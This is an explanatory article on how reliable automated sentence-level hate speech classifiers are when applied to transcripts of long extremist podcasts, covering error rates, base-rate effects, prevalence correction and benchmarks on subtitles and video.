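# Reliability of Automated Sentence-Level Hate Labels on Long-Form Extremist Speech

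## How an episode becomes a list of labelled sentences

Automated hate speech detection uses software to decide whether a piece of text attacks people for belonging to a group. Researchers developed it mostly on tweets and comments, and some now apply it to podcasts, livestreams and videos. They transcribe a recording, split the transcript into sentences, and run each one through a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories. The classifier gives each sentence a sentence-level label, either hateful or not hateful, based on that sentence alone.

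The appeal of automated labels is that people can use them in place of listening when a collection is too large to hear in full. *Infrastructures of Listening* (Ruest, Wiens and colleagues, 2026) describes ManoWhisper, a system that labels a collection of more than 90,000 extremist and adjacent podcast episodes. The collection runs to 100,000 hours, which would take over eleven years to play end to end. With the labels, a researcher can rank shows by their flagged sentences, a platform can choose recordings for review, and a company assembling training text for a language model can remove the flagged passages.

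How far the labels can be trusted depends a good deal on who is talking. *A Digital Megaphone* (Allchorn, 2024) describes far-right podcasts that run for hours, win listeners over with a calm and intimate manner, and replace slurs with code words, partly to stay within platform rules. Extremist hosts also joke, read out other people's words and spread an argument over many sentences.

### Hate, extremism, misogyny and toxicity

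Studies of harmful speech use these four words loosely, and a sentence can fit one of them while missing another.

Hate speech attacks or demeans people because of a group characteristic such as race, religion, sex or sexual orientation. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a similar definition, which excludes remarks about states, religious leaders and tenets of faith, but notes that international human rights law has no universal definition. "People from over the border are born lazy" counts as hate speech even if the speaker sounds friendly and has no political views.

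Extremist speech promotes an ideology of hostility to an out-group or to democratic rights. "Elections have had their day, and our movement should finish them off" is extremist in this sense, although it demeans nobody for their race or sex. The UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* covers ideologies of violence, hatred or intolerance that aim to destroy other people's rights or to overturn parliamentary democracy. It tells officials to look first for intention and then for a pattern of behaviour, with three or more instances in six months as a rough guide. The definition is still current, and a written statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 9th March 2026* (2026) promises to embed it across government. A classifier that takes one sentence at a time could not apply this definition, however accurate it was, because a single sentence cannot show a pattern of behaviour.

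Misogyny is hostility towards women, but researchers disagree about what counts. *An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny* (Guest, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) counts abuse directed at women or at a closely related group such as feminists, and includes mild, implicit forms, such as statements that a man should control what a woman does. By that definition, "My wife doesn't get a say in where we live" is misogynistic, though an annotator looking for attacks on a group could reasonably leave it unlabelled. The philosopher Kate Manne instead reserves the word for the "law enforcement branch of a patriarchal order" and calls the ideology that justifies the order sexism, as The Nation's *What Misogyny Does* reports.

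Toxicity mostly means rudeness, so "Shut up, you idiot" is toxic even though it has nothing to do with anyone's group. The standard tool for measuring it is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one of the kind that makes people leave a discussion. They also found studies that use toxicity scores to answer questions about hate speech without mentioning that the two differ. The service's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

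### From audio to a count

The labelling pipeline first transcribes the episode, then applies text moderation to the transcript. *LLMs-Integrated Automatic Hate Speech Recognition Using Controllable Text Generation Models* (2026) likewise describes hate detection on audio platforms as an extension of the methods for text.

Suppose a podcast guest tells a story about a pompous uncle. She imitates his voice and says, "Women can't drive." The host laughs and says her own sister drives a lorry for a living.

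The first step is speech recognition, usually with Whisper, a model from OpenAI. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet with imperfect transcripts, which, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), makes it robust to accents and background noise. Whisper turns the guest's sentence into three words of text. The transcript omits the pompous voice and records the laugh only if the software inserts a tag for it.

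A transcript can be accurate word for word and still omit the tone that made a remark offensive or made it a joke, as *Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) shows. The team assembled 32,561 audio clips and found that 6,728 of them, about a fifth, had harmless words and were toxic only because of their delivery. That share doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary talk, because the team looked for such clips and made 12,816 of the total with synthetic voices, using scripts meant to be harmless on paper.

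The next step, diarization, is optional and uses software to work out which speaker said which words. Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2024) point out in *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus* that Whisper does not do this. They ran a separate program on 370,000 episodes and found a single main speaker in only 37% of them. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (2025) used WhisperX, which combines Whisper with diarization, on podcast episodes of 30 to 60 minutes. Without diarization, the words of a host, a hostile guest and a politician in a clip all run together in the transcript. Even with it, speakers get only generic labels such as "speaker 1", and attaching names is error-prone. Litterer and colleagues' software wrongly labelled the actor Ryan Reynolds as a podcast host because he appears in an advertisement that many podcasts carry.

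Then a program splits the transcript into sentences. Speech has no full stops, so the software partly decides where each sentence ends. Each sentence goes to the classifier alone, so "Women can't drive" arrives without the uncle or the lorry. Losing the context can make a sentence seem hateful, but it can also hide hate. If a host spends five minutes on immigrants and finishes with "Well, you know what they're like," the last sentence alone doesn't show who "they" are. Some projects don't cut at sentences. *Forgive or forget* (2026) divides any recording longer than 20 seconds before transcription, corrects the capital letters and punctuation, and passes the text to a toxicity classifier called Detoxify. The classifier still processes each piece without the words on the other side of the cut.

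The classifier scores each sentence using only its words and what it learned in training, which may not include what the show's regular audience knows. Allchorn's example is "globalist", which often stands in for "Jew" on far-right shows but is an ordinary word elsewhere. A context-free scorer such as Perspective gives a sentence containing "globalist" the same score regardless of its source.

A threshold turns the score into a label, so that every sentence scoring above, say, 0.5 counts as hateful. Hartmann and colleagues show that a Perspective score of 0.5 can't be read as an even chance that the sentence is hateful, or as moderate severity, because Jigsaw scaled the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real conversation. They also show that researchers chose their thresholds study by study, often without reporting why. Scores also changed between versions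 of Perspective. When another team rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

Finally, someone adds up the flags for each episode and each show. A total of 40 could consist of 40 sneers or 40 calls for expulsion, and the scores could all be 0.51 or all be 0.99. The total may also include the guest's impression of her uncle, counted as one hateful sentence attributed to the show.

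### What the error measures mean

Suppose that careful listeners have judged 100 sentences from a show, and a classifier has judged the same 100. The numbers here are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Prevalence is the true percentage of sentences that are hateful under the stated definition, here 10%. The flagged share is the percentage that the classifier marks as hateful, here 12%. Half of the classifier's flags are wrong, but the two percentages are close because the six false alarms happen to roughly offset the four misses. A reader who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that the classifier works well.

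Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are hateful, here 6 of 12, or 50%. Recall is the share of hateful sentences that the classifier flags, 6 of 10, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sentences that it flags, 6 of 90, or about 7%. People often confuse this rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 50% in the same table. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.55 here. It is low whenever precision or recall is low.

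Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 90%. But a program that never flagged anything would also score 90% on these sentences, so accuracy is a poor measure when hate is rare. Guest and colleagues' baseline classifier for misogyny on Reddit had the same problem, with an accuracy of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.43.

Raising the threshold usually increases precision but reduces recall, and lowering it does the reverse. No threshold will fix a classifier that measures the wrong thing. Hartmann and colleagues cite a comparison of Perspective's scores with human coding of political incivility in tweets by members of Congress, in which the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33.

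### Two families of classifier

Most of the older classifiers, and many still in use, are small language models of a type called BERT, which have already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model by running thousands of labelled posts through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The finished model classifies text using whatever patterns separated the posts labelled hateful from the rest, including accidental ones, because it has no definition of hate to apply.

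The alternative is a large language model, the kind behind chatbots. The researcher can skip the training and write a prompt that contains the definition, the sentence and a request for a label. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026) prints such a prompt, which instructs the model to identify the assumption implied in a text and then answer YES or NO on whether the text is misogynous. The prompt also supplies dictionary entries for online slang, which restores some of the audience knowledge that the pipeline lost. A prompt could also include the preceding ten sentences or the speaker's name, but if it gives only the sentence to be labelled, a large model has no more context than a small one.

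Including a definition in a prompt does not guarantee better labels. *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs* (Mahajan and Rangaswamy, 2025) tested several models on sorting Indian posts into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech. GPT-4o, with only a prompt, reached an average F1 of 0.52 across the three categories, while a far smaller Llama model reached 0.66 after fine-tuning on labelled examples. These are 2024 models, and the test contained only extreme speech, so the figures do not show how well either approach separates hateful sentences from harmless ones. But they suggest that local examples taught the models distinctions that the category names did not convey.

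Fine-tuned classifiers are also a problem for podcasts because they were trained on other kinds of material. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets. Seventy drew on Twitter, now X, and most of the others on Facebook, news comments, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites. The closest material to speech that the survey singles out is a set of Russian subtitles from *South Park*. Twenty-three of the datasets came with no definition of what they labelled. For 73, the compilers found at least some of their material through keyword searches, which Guest and colleagues warn favour explicit abuse over subtle abuse.

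A tweet is short, and its author has usually tried to make it understandable on its own. Unscripted talk is full of false starts, sentences that change direction halfway, and words like "they" and "that" which refer to something said a minute earlier. The transcripts that Litterer and colleagues collected average about 6,000 words each. A classifier tuned on posts may still do well on these transcripts, but its score on a test set of posts is weak evidence that it will.

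### What evidence there is

No published study appears to have checked sentence labels against a random, hand-labelled sample of extremist podcasts. Such a check would measure precision, recall and prevalence directly. Without it, the labels' reliability has to be judged from several less direct sources.

The number of false flags per episode can be calculated from an assumed error rate, but the rate itself has to come from elsewhere. Benchmark tests on speech, subtitles and video provide rates for material that resembles extremist talk to varying degrees. Other researchers have written sentences containing a quotation, a joke or a coded term to find out which of these cause a classifier to make mistakes. These tests don't measure how often such mistakes occur on a real show. Context experiments present the same sentence with and without the surrounding text to measure how many labels depend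 on context that is lost when an episode is split into sentences.

Human annotators also disagree, which limits what a "correct" label can mean. Studies usually measure their agreement beyond chance with a statistic called kappa. Finally, some projects have already labelled extremist and political podcasts and published the counts. Where they checked the flagged sentences by hand, their results are the closest thing to a direct measurement of reliability. These checks measure only precision, because they don't include the hateful sentences that the classifier failed to flag.

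## How small error rates add up over a long episode

Any classifier with a 2% false positive rate will rarely mislabel a given non-hateful sentence, but it will produce dozens of false flags over a long episode. If hateful sentences are rare enough, the false flags will outnumber the correct ones.

### Precision when hate is rare

A hypothetical episode of 2,000 sentences would last more than two and a half hours at an ordinary talking speed. Suppose 1% of the sentences are hateful (the prevalence, p), and the classifier flags 80% of the hateful sentences (the recall, r) and 2% of the harmless ones (the false positive rate, f).

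In a 2,000-sentence episode with 20 hateful sentences, the classifier catches 16 of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 1,980 harmless sentences, or about 40. That makes about 56 flags in all, or 2.8% of the episode. Only 16 are correct, so precision is about 29%.

For any other rates, the hateful flagged sentences make up a share pr of the episode, and the harmless flagged ones a share (1 − p)f. So:

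precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The same formula applies to medical tests, where *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives it under the name of positive predictive value. Here is what it yields with recall fixed at 80%:

| Prevalence | f = 2% | f = 0.5% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| 1% | 29% | 62% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 14% | 44% |

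Raising recall improves precision much less than lowering the false-positive rate, f. Catching all 20 hateful sentences in the example would raise precision only from 29% to 34%, while cutting f to 0.5% instead would raise it to 62%. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues calculate in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) that when one item in a thousand breaks a rule, even an f of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts to lower f while keeping recall above a set minimum.

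For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022. On average, 0.7% were hateful, and the figure was below 2% in every language and country they covered. Even the best public model for each sample had no threshold at which precision and recall both exceeded 50%. This was partly because hate was rare and partly because the models confused it with language that was offensive but not hateful, which was far more common.

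Extremist podcasts presumably contain more hate than random tweets. If 10% of sentences were hateful, four in five of the flags from the classifier in the example would be correct. Its flags could therefore be fairly trustworthy on the worst shows in a collection and mostly wrong on the milder ones.

Dobi and colleagues report that most false positives at Pinterest are borderline cases under its policy. Podcasts could be different, since a false positive there might be a guest's imitation of her uncle, which isn't borderline hate.

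### Flags on a harmless episode

If none of the 2,000 sentences is hateful, the classifier labels each one correctly with probability 1 − f, and all n of them correctly with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^n. When f is 0.1%, which would be excellent by current standards, that chance is about 86%. Getting it below 5% would require an f of about one in 39,000.

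The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one sentence doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. On a real show, errors cluster. If the hosts keep returning to a joke that the classifier mislabels, or spend an hour on a politician whose surname resembles a slur, the classifier repeats the same mistake throughout the episode.

Clustering changes how false flags are spread across episodes but not their expected number, which is still f × n, or two per episode when f is 0.1%. If false flags came only in bursts of ten, just 18% of harmless episodes would have any, but each of those would have at least ten and look like a serious case.

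Clustering also means that 2,000 sentences from one episode carry less information than 2,000 sentences from across a show. A margin of error that ignores this will be too narrow. One remedy is to calculate the margin by resampling whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when comparing reviews of scientific papers, resampling entire papers rather than individual pairs of comments within them. For podcasts, the group would be the episode, or the show if the errors come from a host's habits.

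### Counts, shares, maxima and averages

A project has to summarize thousands of sentence scores for each episode, and which show looks worse can depend on how it does this. Of two more invented episodes, one is short and rude throughout, while the other is long and calm apart from a single vicious passage.

| Summary | Short, rude episode (400 sentences) | Long, calm episode (2,400 sentences) | Which looks worse |
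|---|---|---|---|
| Count of flags | 12 | 24 | Long |
| Flagged share | 3% | 1% | Short |
| Highest score | 0.70 | 0.97 | Long |
| Average score | 0.25 | 0.06 | Short |

The number of flagged sentences grows with an episode's length, even on a show where the hosts never say anything hateful. Shares and averages don't, but harmless talk dilutes them. Another three hours of chat about fishing would roughly halve the long episode's flagged share, although the vicious passage would be unchanged. In an average, a lot of mild rudeness can also outweigh a few open attacks.

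The highest score in an episode is useful for finding passages that a person should hear. *A Bootstrapped Model to Detect Abuse and Intent in White Supremacist Corpora* (2020) rated each document by its highest-scoring run of three adjacent segments, since an author may be abusive in one segment and express intent in the next. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) still uses this kind of rule, counting a peer-review comment as toxic if any window of its text is toxic.

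The maximum score over many parts tends to be higher than the maximum over few, because there are more chances for one part to score high. This matters for the ranking in Rizwan, Deb and colleagues (2025), *Toxicity Begets Toxicity*, which covers 52 political podcasts. They cut speech into 17-second chunks, joined up to four chunks into a segment of about a minute, and gave each segment the toxicity score of its highest-scoring chunk. They ranked shows by the percentage of episodes with at least one segment scoring 0.7 or higher.

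Suppose that the classifier wrongly scores 0.5% of harmless chunks as toxic, that these errors are independent, and that one such chunk makes the whole episode count as toxic. A harmless half-hour episode then has a 41% chance of counting as toxic, and a harmless three-hour episode has a 96% chance. Even with a perfect classifier, a three-hour episode would be more likely to count as toxic than a half-hour one, because its speakers have six times as long to say something toxic.

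Rizwan and colleagues report that the toxic segments were longer on average than the segments around them, and infer that people speak for longer when they are at their most toxic. They may be right, but the same rule would produce some of this pattern even if length and toxicity were unrelated, because a segment of four chunks has nearly four times the chance of reaching 0.7 that a segment of one chunk has.

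Averaging also poses a problem, because the result depends on the size of the pieces. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) scored whole documents, then averaged scores over chunks of 2,000 and 5,000 characters. It warns that a whole-document score does not accurately describe the shorter samples cut from that document.

The flagged share is probably the least bad of the four measures for comparing shows, because its expected value doesn't depend on episode length. It can still differ from the true prevalence, as in the worked episode, where the flagged share was 2.8% and the true prevalence was 1%.

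### Correcting the flagged share

Anyone who knows r and f can work backwards from the flagged share to the prevalence. The flagged share is rp + f(1 − p), and solving for p gives:

p = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. In the worked episode, it gives (0.0278 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.01, the true rate of 1%.

Because f makes up most of the flagged share, a small error in the assumed f can greatly change the corrected prevalence. Suppose an analyst assumes that f is 2% for every show, and two shows each have a true prevalence of 1%. The corrected prevalence is 1.6% for the show where f is really 2.5%, and 0.4% for the show where f is really 1.5%. If f is really 0.9%, the flagged share falls below 2% and the formula returns a negative number, which at least reveals that something is wrong. *On the limits and opportunities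 of AI reviewers* sets such results to zero.

Estimating f from a small test is nearly as bad. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with no infections. Most of that uncertainty came from the false positive rate, which was estimated from 32 people without the virus.

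*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) studied a rarer target, found in about one in a thousand police crash reports. It applied the formula only to reports picked out by an initial filter, 78% of which were true cases, rather than to the whole collection. A weak classifier is also a problem because the denominator approaches zero as r approaches f. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the margin of error can then widen sharply.

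The error rates must also be measured on the same unit as the flagged share. *Catching One in Five* (2026) measured recall over patterns of failure in an automated agent's conversations but needed recall for single turns, so it treated its corrected figures only as rough illustrations. Likewise, an error rate measured on tweets or one-minute segments should not be used to correct a share of sentences. The same paper describes a batch in which the classifier flagged nothing, and no correction could recover the true figure for that batch.

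If the aim is only to compare shows, their error rates need not be known as long as they are equal. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that the false positive term then cancels and the difference between two groups is multiplied by r − f, which shrinks it. With the rates from the worked episode, shows at 1% and 3% prevalence would have flagged shares of 2.8% and 4.3%. The order is right, but the second show appears to have about 1.5 times the prevalence of the first, when it actually has three times.

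However, different podcasts are unlikely to have equal error rates. Suppose a history show has a hate speech prevalence of 1% and reads out old propaganda, which raises its false positive rate (f) to 3%. A calmly spoken extremist show has a prevalence of 2% and an f of 1.5%. If recall is 80% for both, 3.8% of the history show's sentences are flagged and 3.1% of the extremist show's, so the history show wrongly ranks as more hateful.

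Error rates also change over time. If hosts take up new code words and recall drops from 80% to 40%, correcting with the old rates would make prevalence appear to fall by half, even though only the vocabulary had changed. The software can change too. Wu and Resnick (2024) noticed in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that Perspective began giving many comments much lower scores in May 2022.

Wu and Resnick calibrated Perspective's scores against 3,460 hand-labelled comments from August 2021, then used them to estimate toxicity on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube for each week of 2022. One method assumed, as the Rogan-Gladen correction does, that the scores of toxic comments and of harmless comments each keep the same distribution. Another assumed that a comment with a given score keeps the same chance of being toxic. Late in the year, Twitter appeared less toxic than Reddit under the first assumption and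 more toxic under the second. Wu and Resnick thought the second more plausible here, partly because its estimates stayed fairly steady when Perspective changed. The gap between the methods was much larger than the sampling error, so more data of the same kind wouldn't have shown which was right.

### Repairing the estimate with hand labels

Measuring the classifier's errors on the show itself is safer than taking values of r and f from elsewhere. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) starts from the classifier's average over the whole collection and subtracts its average error on a random hand-labelled sample. Suppose the classifier flags 2.8% of a show's 200,000 sentences. Listeners label 1,000 sentences chosen at random and find 10 hateful, but the classifier flags 28 of them. It overstates the hateful share by 1.8 percentage points, so the corrected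 estimate for the show is 1.0%.

The listeners' own figure, 10 in 1,000, is already an unbiased estimate, and with the error rates used here, adding the classifier makes it less precise. The hand labels alone have a margin of error of about ±0.6 points, and the corrected estimate about ±0.9. The classifier gets about 2.2% of all sentences wrong while only 1% are hateful, so its average error is harder to estimate than the rate of hate itself. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, when few items have hand labels, the corrected estimate is less precise than hand labels alone if the variance of the classifier's labels is more than twice their covariance with the true ones.

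*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the classifier's labels between 0 (ignored) and 1 (fully used). In the example, the best weight is about 0.29, which shrinks the margin to ±0.5 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that the proportion of hand labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the classifier's labels and the true ones. That is 0.22 here, so the classifier saves the listeners only about a fifth of their work.

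If 1% of sentences are hateful, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Estimating prevalence from hand labels alone takes a random sample of about 1,500 sentences for a margin of ±0.5 percentage points, and about 6,100 for ±0.25. Measuring recall to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 hateful sentences, which means hand-labeling about 6,000 random ones. These figures assume that sentences are independent, and clustering increases the sample sizes required.

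Much smaller samples can work when the category is common. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) tested a method called design-based supervised learning with 100 hand labels per task. On a toxicity task, the share estimated from a language model's uncorrected labels was off by about 35 percentage points, and the method removed practically all of that bias. But on a show where 1% of sentences are hateful, 100 random hand labels would leave a margin of error of about ±2 points, twice the share being measured.

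Design-based supervised learning starts with a predicted label for every sentence. If a person has also labelled the sentence, the method adds the human label minus the prediction, divided by the sentence's chance of being chosen for hand-labelling. A hand-labelled sentence that had a 1% chance of selection therefore represents 100 like it. The researcher can then average the adjusted labels, or use them to test, for example, whether episodes with guests contain more hate. Every sentence's chance of selection must be known and above zero.

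Checking only the flagged sentences does not meet that requirement. Listeners who reviewed all 56 flags in the worked episode would find that 16 were correct. They would get the same result if the hosts had used code words and the classifier had missed 200 hateful sentences instead of four.

The sample can still favour flagged sentences, as long as some unflagged ones get in and the calculation allows for the imbalance. Suppose the listeners label 2,000 of the show's 200,000 sentences. A purely random sample gives a margin of ±0.44 points, but 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged sentences give ±0.28. The 1,000 unflagged sentences will contain only about two hateful ones, and each of those represents nearly 200 in the full show, so a single doubtful verdict can shift the estimate by a tenth of a point. (All of these methods take the listeners' verdicts as correct, which is itself open to question.)

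At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that sampling by risk score gave labellers 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels. But relying too heavily on the score made estimates less precise. In one simulation, an extreme setting made the margin of error nearly three times as wide as a moderate one. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, go further by choosing each new item based on the labels collected so far, while keeping every remaining item's chance of being chosen above zero. They found cases where simpler methods, including plain random sampling, did better.

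The hand-labelled sentences must come from the same shows and period as the total they correct. Song and colleagues warn against reusing sentences that trained the classifier, because its error rate on those will look too low. Even a perfect correction fixes only the total. It can show that about 40 of the 56 flags in an episode are wrong, but someone still has to listen to find out which ones.

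## Accuracy tests on speech, subtitles and video

Developers usually test a classifier on posts held back from the collection they trained it on. A master's thesis from Lisbon shows that a classifier can score well on such posts but do badly on dialogue.

### From tweets to subtitles

Fernandes (2022), in *Root Cause Analysis of Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing*, pooled public datasets of hateful and abusive text and used them to fine-tune DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to detect biased text. In the thesis, biased text means a slur, a stereotype or abuse aimed at a group, which is a little broader than hate speech because the groups include professions. Fernandes trained one model only on tweets and others on tweets mixed with artificial sentences, and trained one of the mixed-data models to name the targeted group as well.

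Fernandes then ran the models on more than five million lines of English subtitles from animated and comedy films and series released between 2010 and 2017. Two annotators checked each of 2,400 randomly chosen lines that the models had flagged, 600 from each run.

| Training data | F1 on its own test set | Subtitles | Flagged lines that both annotators judged biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.90 | Animation | 9.8% |
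| All datasets | 0.85 | Comedy | 1.0% |
| All datasets, naming the group | 0.67 | Animation | 6.2% |
| All datasets, naming the group | 0.67 | Comedy | 0.5% |

Even in the best of the four runs, about nine flags in ten were wrong. The thesis calls the share of correct flags accuracy, but it is precision, because the annotators checked only flagged lines. Disagreement between the annotators explains few of the errors. Counting every disputed line as biased would raise precision across the four runs from 4.4% to only 7.5%.

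The model with an F1 of 0.85 wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless entries in its test set, but fewer than 2% of all lines in the comedy subtitles. Its precision still fell from 80% on the test set to 1% on the subtitles, largely because biased text made up some 38% of the test set and only a tiny part of the subtitles.

Missed lines probably contributed too. If the model had caught 84% of the biased lines, as it did on its test set, only about one comedy line in 5,000 would be biased. That seems low for a genre that Fernandes chose because it often tests the limits of acceptable offence. But nobody labelled the unflagged lines, so recall on subtitles is unknown.

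The models also differed in which lines they flagged. When two of them processed the same animation subtitles, each flagged only about one in eight of the lines the other flagged. A researcher who switched models would have studied a mostly different set of lines.

One of the models tended to flag single-word lines, and Fernandes removed these before the check. Podcast transcripts contain many such lines because hosts say "right" and "exactly" while the other person is talking.

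Fernandes suggests that incomplete sentences and missing context hurt the models, and that a larger model might have done better. Some of the loss had already appeared on written text, where the tweet-trained model's F1 dropped from 0.90 on tweets to 0.77 on the full mixture of datasets.

### Correct labels can mislead too

Film dialogue also shows that accurate labels on single lines can misrepresent a whole film. For *How Hateful are Movies?* (2021), online workers labelled 10,688 subtitles from six films. *Django Unchained* was the most hateful, followed by *BlacKkKlansman* and *American History X*. All three are about racism, and their racist characters speak hateful lines. *South Park* and *The Wolf of Wall Street* had less hate but more offensive language.

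A podcast that plays long clips of extremists to criticize them could rank high for the same reason. The workers labelled text, and *How Hateful are Movies?* suggests that audio and video clips might have resolved some of their disagreements.

Live group conversations on the app Clubhouse are closer to podcasts than film scripts are. For *Hate Speech Detection in Clubhouse* (2021), Mansourifar, Shi and colleagues recorded more than 50 hours of discussion of the Israel–Palestine conflict and transcribed it with Amazon's software. They labelled 468 of the about 11,000 sentences and found 122 hateful. A classifier given Perspective's scores reached an F1 of 0.91, while the same type of classifier given word counts reached 0.66.

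This is encouraging for Perspective, which Jigsaw built for written comments. But the training and test sentences came from the same five rooms, so the 0.91 does not show how a classifier tuned on other material would perform on them. Hate made up 26% of the labelled sentences, although Mansourifar and colleagues describe offensive language as very rare in crowded rooms.

Some labels are also doubtful. One printed example of hate begins "I don't understand why the Israeli people" and then turns into a complaint about the sound. It looks as though somebody interrupted a speaker whose connection was failing, and the software merged the two voices. A classifier that reproduced this label would be scored as correct.

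### Nine-second segments of video

Wang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *HateClipSeg*, came closest to testing sentence labels on hostile speech. They used more than 100 hateful terms to search for videos on YouTube and on BitChute, a lightly moderated site known for extremist material. The videos they kept were 3 to 10 minutes long. They transcribed these with Whisper and used other software to cut them, mostly at sentence boundaries, into 11,714 segments averaging about nine seconds and 18 words.

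Ten students, working in pairs, labelled the segments as normal or offensive. Offensive segments could be hateful, insulting, sexual or violent, or could promote self-harm. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.817 for whole videos but 0.757 for segments.

The team fine-tuned a version of Llama, Meta's open language model, on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. Given only a segment's transcript, the model found 45% of the offensive segments (recall), and 69% of its flags were correct (precision). Adding one still image from the segment raised recall to 67%, with precision at 68%, so F1, which combines the two, rose from 0.55 to 0.67.

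The gain from using images is less clear than it looks because the false positive rate also rose, from about 18% to 28%, judging by the published figures. Precision held up only because nearly half of the test segments were offensive.

These rates probably overstate the false alarms on an ordinary podcast, since the harmless segments came from videos found by searching for slurs. But the model had trained on segments from the same collection, which usually inflates scores. Even a correct flag often marked something other than hate, because only 45% of the offensive segments were hateful.

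Selecting the videos was itself a kind of accuracy test. The searches returned 4,745 videos, and Wang and colleagues kept the 435 that another model, trained on a different video dataset, predicted to be hateful. The annotators found something offensive in 87% of these but hate in only 45%. Its precision would presumably be even lower on videos that didn't come from a search for hateful words. The benchmark also underrepresents any kind of hate that this model tended to miss.

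In another test, a model had to find offensive passages in uncut videos rather than judge ready-made segments. The best F1 was 0.59 when a predicted passage needed a 30% overlap with the true one, and 0.31 when it needed 70%. A moderator who wants to cut a hateful remark and leave the rest of an episode online needs accurate boundaries almost as much as an accurate label.

### Whole videos and one-minute clips

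Other video benchmarks have one label per video, which seems easier. The version of Llama that Wang and colleagues used had previously reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of 0.81 on one of these benchmarks, HateMM. On their segments, it reached 0.69. They attribute the gap partly to the lack of context in short clips.

HateMM contains 1,083 videos, averaging about two and a half minutes, from BitChute and a similar site, Odysee. In *ImpliHateVid*, Rehman, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) collected another 2,009 videos of similar length from the same sites. They separated explicit hate from implicit hate, which relies on implied meanings or coded language, and tested which inputs a classifier needs to recognize each kind.

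| Input | F1 for implicit hate | F1 for explicit hate |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Audio | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Transcript, audio and images | 0.66 | 0.57 |

The classifier caught 74% of the explicitly hateful videos but only 23% of the implicitly hateful ones when it used the transcript alone. When it used all the inputs, it caught 49% of the explicit ones and 67% of the implicit ones. Far-right podcasts that replace slurs with code words are more like the implicit videos, so labeling them by transcript alone could miss much of their hateful content.

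It probably exaggerates the problem, though. The hateful videos averaged 30 to 40 words of speech per minute, compared with about 120 in the HateClipSeg segments, so some of the videos' meaning must have come from pictures, music or on-screen text. A podcast has far more words and often no pictures, so its transcript contains a larger share of the message.

Rehman and colleagues also ran their full system on HateMM and report an F1 of 0.98, compared with 0.66 for a text-only BERT model and 0.71 for the best rival method they tested. The 0.98 warrants some caution because the test set had only 210 videos and because the score is higher than both the precision and the recall printed beside it, which can't happen if all three are averaged the same way.

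Results on Mexican videos were much worse. In *MexHat*, Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante (2026) cut YouTube videos, mostly stand-up comedy, opinion pieces and soap operas, into one-minute clips. Annotators labelled 1,378 of the clips as hateful, offensive or neither, and 202 were labelled hateful. A classifier that used only transcripts identified none of the 39 hateful clips in the test set.

Combining the transcript with audio gave the best macro-F1, at 0.42, but the F1 for hate was only 0.05. Adding video raised the F1 for hate to 0.17 but made the classifier worse at recognizing the other two classes.

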